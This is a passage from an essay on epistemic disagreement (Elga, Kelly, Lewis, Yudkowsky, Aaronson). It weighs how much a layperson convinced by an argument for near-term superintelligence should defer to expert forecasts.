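Elga's rule still applies even though the layperson and the experts aren't peers. Before she read the argument, she might have said that if she disagreed with most experts about AI, the experts would be right nine times in ten. If she gives her own 70% a weight of one-tenth and the experts' 20% nine-tenths, she ends up at 25%.

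There are exceptions. If Christensen's friend had said that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill, he could reasonably have concluded that she had made a mistake. A layperson can sometimes spot experts' mistakes in a similar way. AI Impacts' respondents gave a much later date for machines that can do every occupation than for machines that can do every task, although the two milestones are nearly equivalent. That inconsistency is a good reason to trust both dates less. But it doesn't show that AGI will come early, since the earlier date could be the mistaken one.

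Elga also limits his rule. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so neither already regards the other as a peer. The layperson might similarly decide that the sceptical experts are wrong about intelligence, computing power and economic growth, and conclude that she shouldn't defer to them. This would be reasonable if she had checked her judgements on those subjects independently. If her judgements all came from the same essay, she would be using its conclusions to dismiss the people best placed to criticise it.

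Thomas Kelly thinks conciliation ignores what the original evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance, but one person misreads it as 70% and another as 90%. If they split the difference, both will believe 80%. On a strict version of the equal weight view, 80% would then be reasonable, although neither person ever had a good reason for it. On Kelly's "total evidence view", a reasonable belief depends both on the original evidence and on what other people conclude from it.

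If the argument for superintelligence is strong, the layperson can, on Kelly's view, stay closer to 70% than someone persuaded by a weak argument, but both people would find their argument convincing. Kelly also accepts that as more peers independently reach the same conclusion, their opinions can outweigh the original evidence almost completely. Hundreds of experts who share the same errors therefore do much less to outweigh a good argument than hundreds who don't.

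### The case for epistemic modesty

Lewis defended a stronger kind of deference in 2017. He argued that in nearly all cases, your belief should follow the balance of opinion among your peers and people who know more than you, and that your own conviction should count no more than any other peer's.

Lewis argues mainly from symmetry. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, an equally good judge with the same information, is 40% sure. Someone who knows nothing else about the tree should say 60%. Over 10,000 such trees, this outsider would do better by averaging their estimates than by consistently siding with either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so Lewis thinks they should average their estimates too. Adam's 80% already reflects his reasons, so he would count them twice if he used them to move back from 60%.

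Averaging opinions also reduces random error. When someone else is a much better judge than you, your own view adds almost nothing to theirs. Lewis compares it to a sundial consulted after reading an atomic clock.

In its simplest form, this would leave the layperson at about 20%, since she is one person against LEAP's 339 experts. But Lewis accepts that opinions which aren't independent should count for less. At an r of 0.3, the 339 experts are worth about 3.3 independent ones. If she were as accurate as an expert and her errors had nothing to do with theirs, her weighted average would be:

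(1 × 70% + 3.3 × 20%) ÷ 4.3 = 32%

If her errors are typically twice as large as an expert's, her weight falls to a quarter, and the answer is about 23%. Both figures are illustrative, but they are much closer to the experts' view than to hers.

Even a quarter may be too much, because she got the argument from someone else. If the argument's author belongs to the surveyed group, the survey already includes that person's opinion. Her agreement adds evidence only if she would probably have noticed a flaw in the argument.

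Lewis is also suspicious of arguments that seem to settle a question at once. For example, many economists support a minimum wage even though they know the introductory-course argument that makes it look obvious that a minimum wage hurts low-paid workers, presumably because they know other things as well. If a layperson thinks many AI researchers have never considered the argument that convinced her, Lewis suggests that she forecast what they would think after considering it and, if possible, show it to them and find out.

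The 2023 debate came close to such a test, and it barely changed the sceptics' minds. But they already expected very capable AI by 2100, so an argument that AI will eventually become extremely capable would have added little to what they believed. The layperson needs better evidence than that for 2039 in particular.

### Objections and replies

Modesty requires choosing which experts to defer to, and that can be difficult. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether explosives would soon become many orders of magnitude more powerful. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, you had to know that the question was about physics. AI forecasting has the same problem, because AI researchers, company staff and superforecasters give different dates and there is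 no agreed way to rank them. Lewis admits that as these choices become more complicated, modesty begins to look like the personal judgement it was supposed to replace.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, makes more fundamental objections in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published in November 2017. MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017) describes the book's subject as a generalised notion of efficient markets, which readers can use to judge where society will be effective. Scott Alexander explains the idea in *Book Review* (2017). A $20 note won't lie on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week, because thousands of people would pick it up. For the same reason, your uncle is unlikely to notice before Wall Street does that Google's shares are underpriced. But if nobody gains by correcting a mistake, it can last for years.

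The book's best-known example is the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky believed for years that its monetary policy was far too tight, and the Bank eventually changed course. Alexander uses made-up scores to explain how the officials' incentives might have kept the old policy in place. Officials get 10 points for a boom under either policy. If the economy collapses, they get 0 under the respectable tight policy and −10 under the unconventional loose one. Suppose the loose policy has a 70% chance of producing a boom and the tight one 50%. The officials expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points from the loose policy and 5 from the tight one, so they choose the policy that is worse for the country.

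AI forecasters may face similar incentives. AI Impacts paid its respondents the same $50 whether they were right or wrong, and a researcher who wrongly predicts AGI soon may look more foolish than one who wrongly predicts it late. An error in survey dates could therefore last much longer than an error in a share price. But this doesn't show whether the dates are too early or too late, or that a layperson can do better. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that people who look carelessly for broken institutions will see them everywhere, even where they don't exist.

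He also thinks modest people ignore evidence. Someone who is awake has evidence that a dreamer lacks, even though most dreamers also believe they are awake. If you ignored that evidence and considered only your belief that you are awake, you would have to give about a 33% chance that you are dreaming now, because people sleep for a third of their lives. Likewise, if the layperson has checked the argument against measured trends and looked for the best criticism, she is entitled to take that into account. She shouldn't judge herself only as "someone convinced by a dramatic prediction", a group that includes members of doomsday cults.

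Lewis replies by asking what makes a dissenter better than the experts. Showing that the experts are biased isn't enough, because the dissenter may have the same biases and less knowledge. Many people with mistaken theories can also explain why the establishment won't listen. His impression is that successful contrarians, like venture capitalists, are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. One reader suggested that Yudkowsky test his approach in a forecasting tournament, where the combined forecast usually beats almost every individual. Superforecasters show that some people should trust their own judgement over the average person's, but they have track records to support doing so.

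Yudkowsky's better answer is that a layperson only has to choose between experts who already disagree, not outdo them herself. On Bank of Japan policy, he followed the economist Scott Sumner and others who shared Sumner's position rather than inventing his own. He compares this with picking the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it. The layperson can make a similar choice about AI, because a minority of experts expect very capable AI soon. But people pick a runner by looking at earlier races, and there has been no earlier AGI on which to judge the experts. Yudkowsky also admits that many people who look for a correct contrarian end up trusting faith healers.

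The computer scientist Scott Aaronson liked the book and summarised when its approach works in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. A random blogger could plausibly be right that a central bank's policy is foolish, since insiders who agreed might be unable to act, but is very unlikely to be right that IBM's shares are mispriced. One of Aaronson's readers objected that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own. That is a fair concern about AI in particular, because MIRI depends on individual donors, who have more reason to give if they are worried about AI. Aaronson replied that someone with this fault can still be worth listening to, especially if you can predict which subjects they tend to be right about.

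The layperson can accept much of this without returning to 70%. Weak incentives and shared errors are good reasons to treat the experts' 20% as uncertain, and a careful reading of the argument may justify a somewhat higher estimate. To go much higher, she would need evidence most of the experts haven't considered, or a minority of experts whose earlier AI forecasts were clearly better.

She also doesn't have to settle the dispute before acting, because a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2039 is already plenty of reason to prepare. Karnofsky argues against waiting for a consensus like the one on climate change, because transformative AI could arrive before a mature field is studying when it will. He also points out that an idea people ignore until experts agree on it may never get the criticism that would show whether it is wrong. These are good reasons to investigate the argument and prepare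 in case it is right, but they don't make it more likely to be true.
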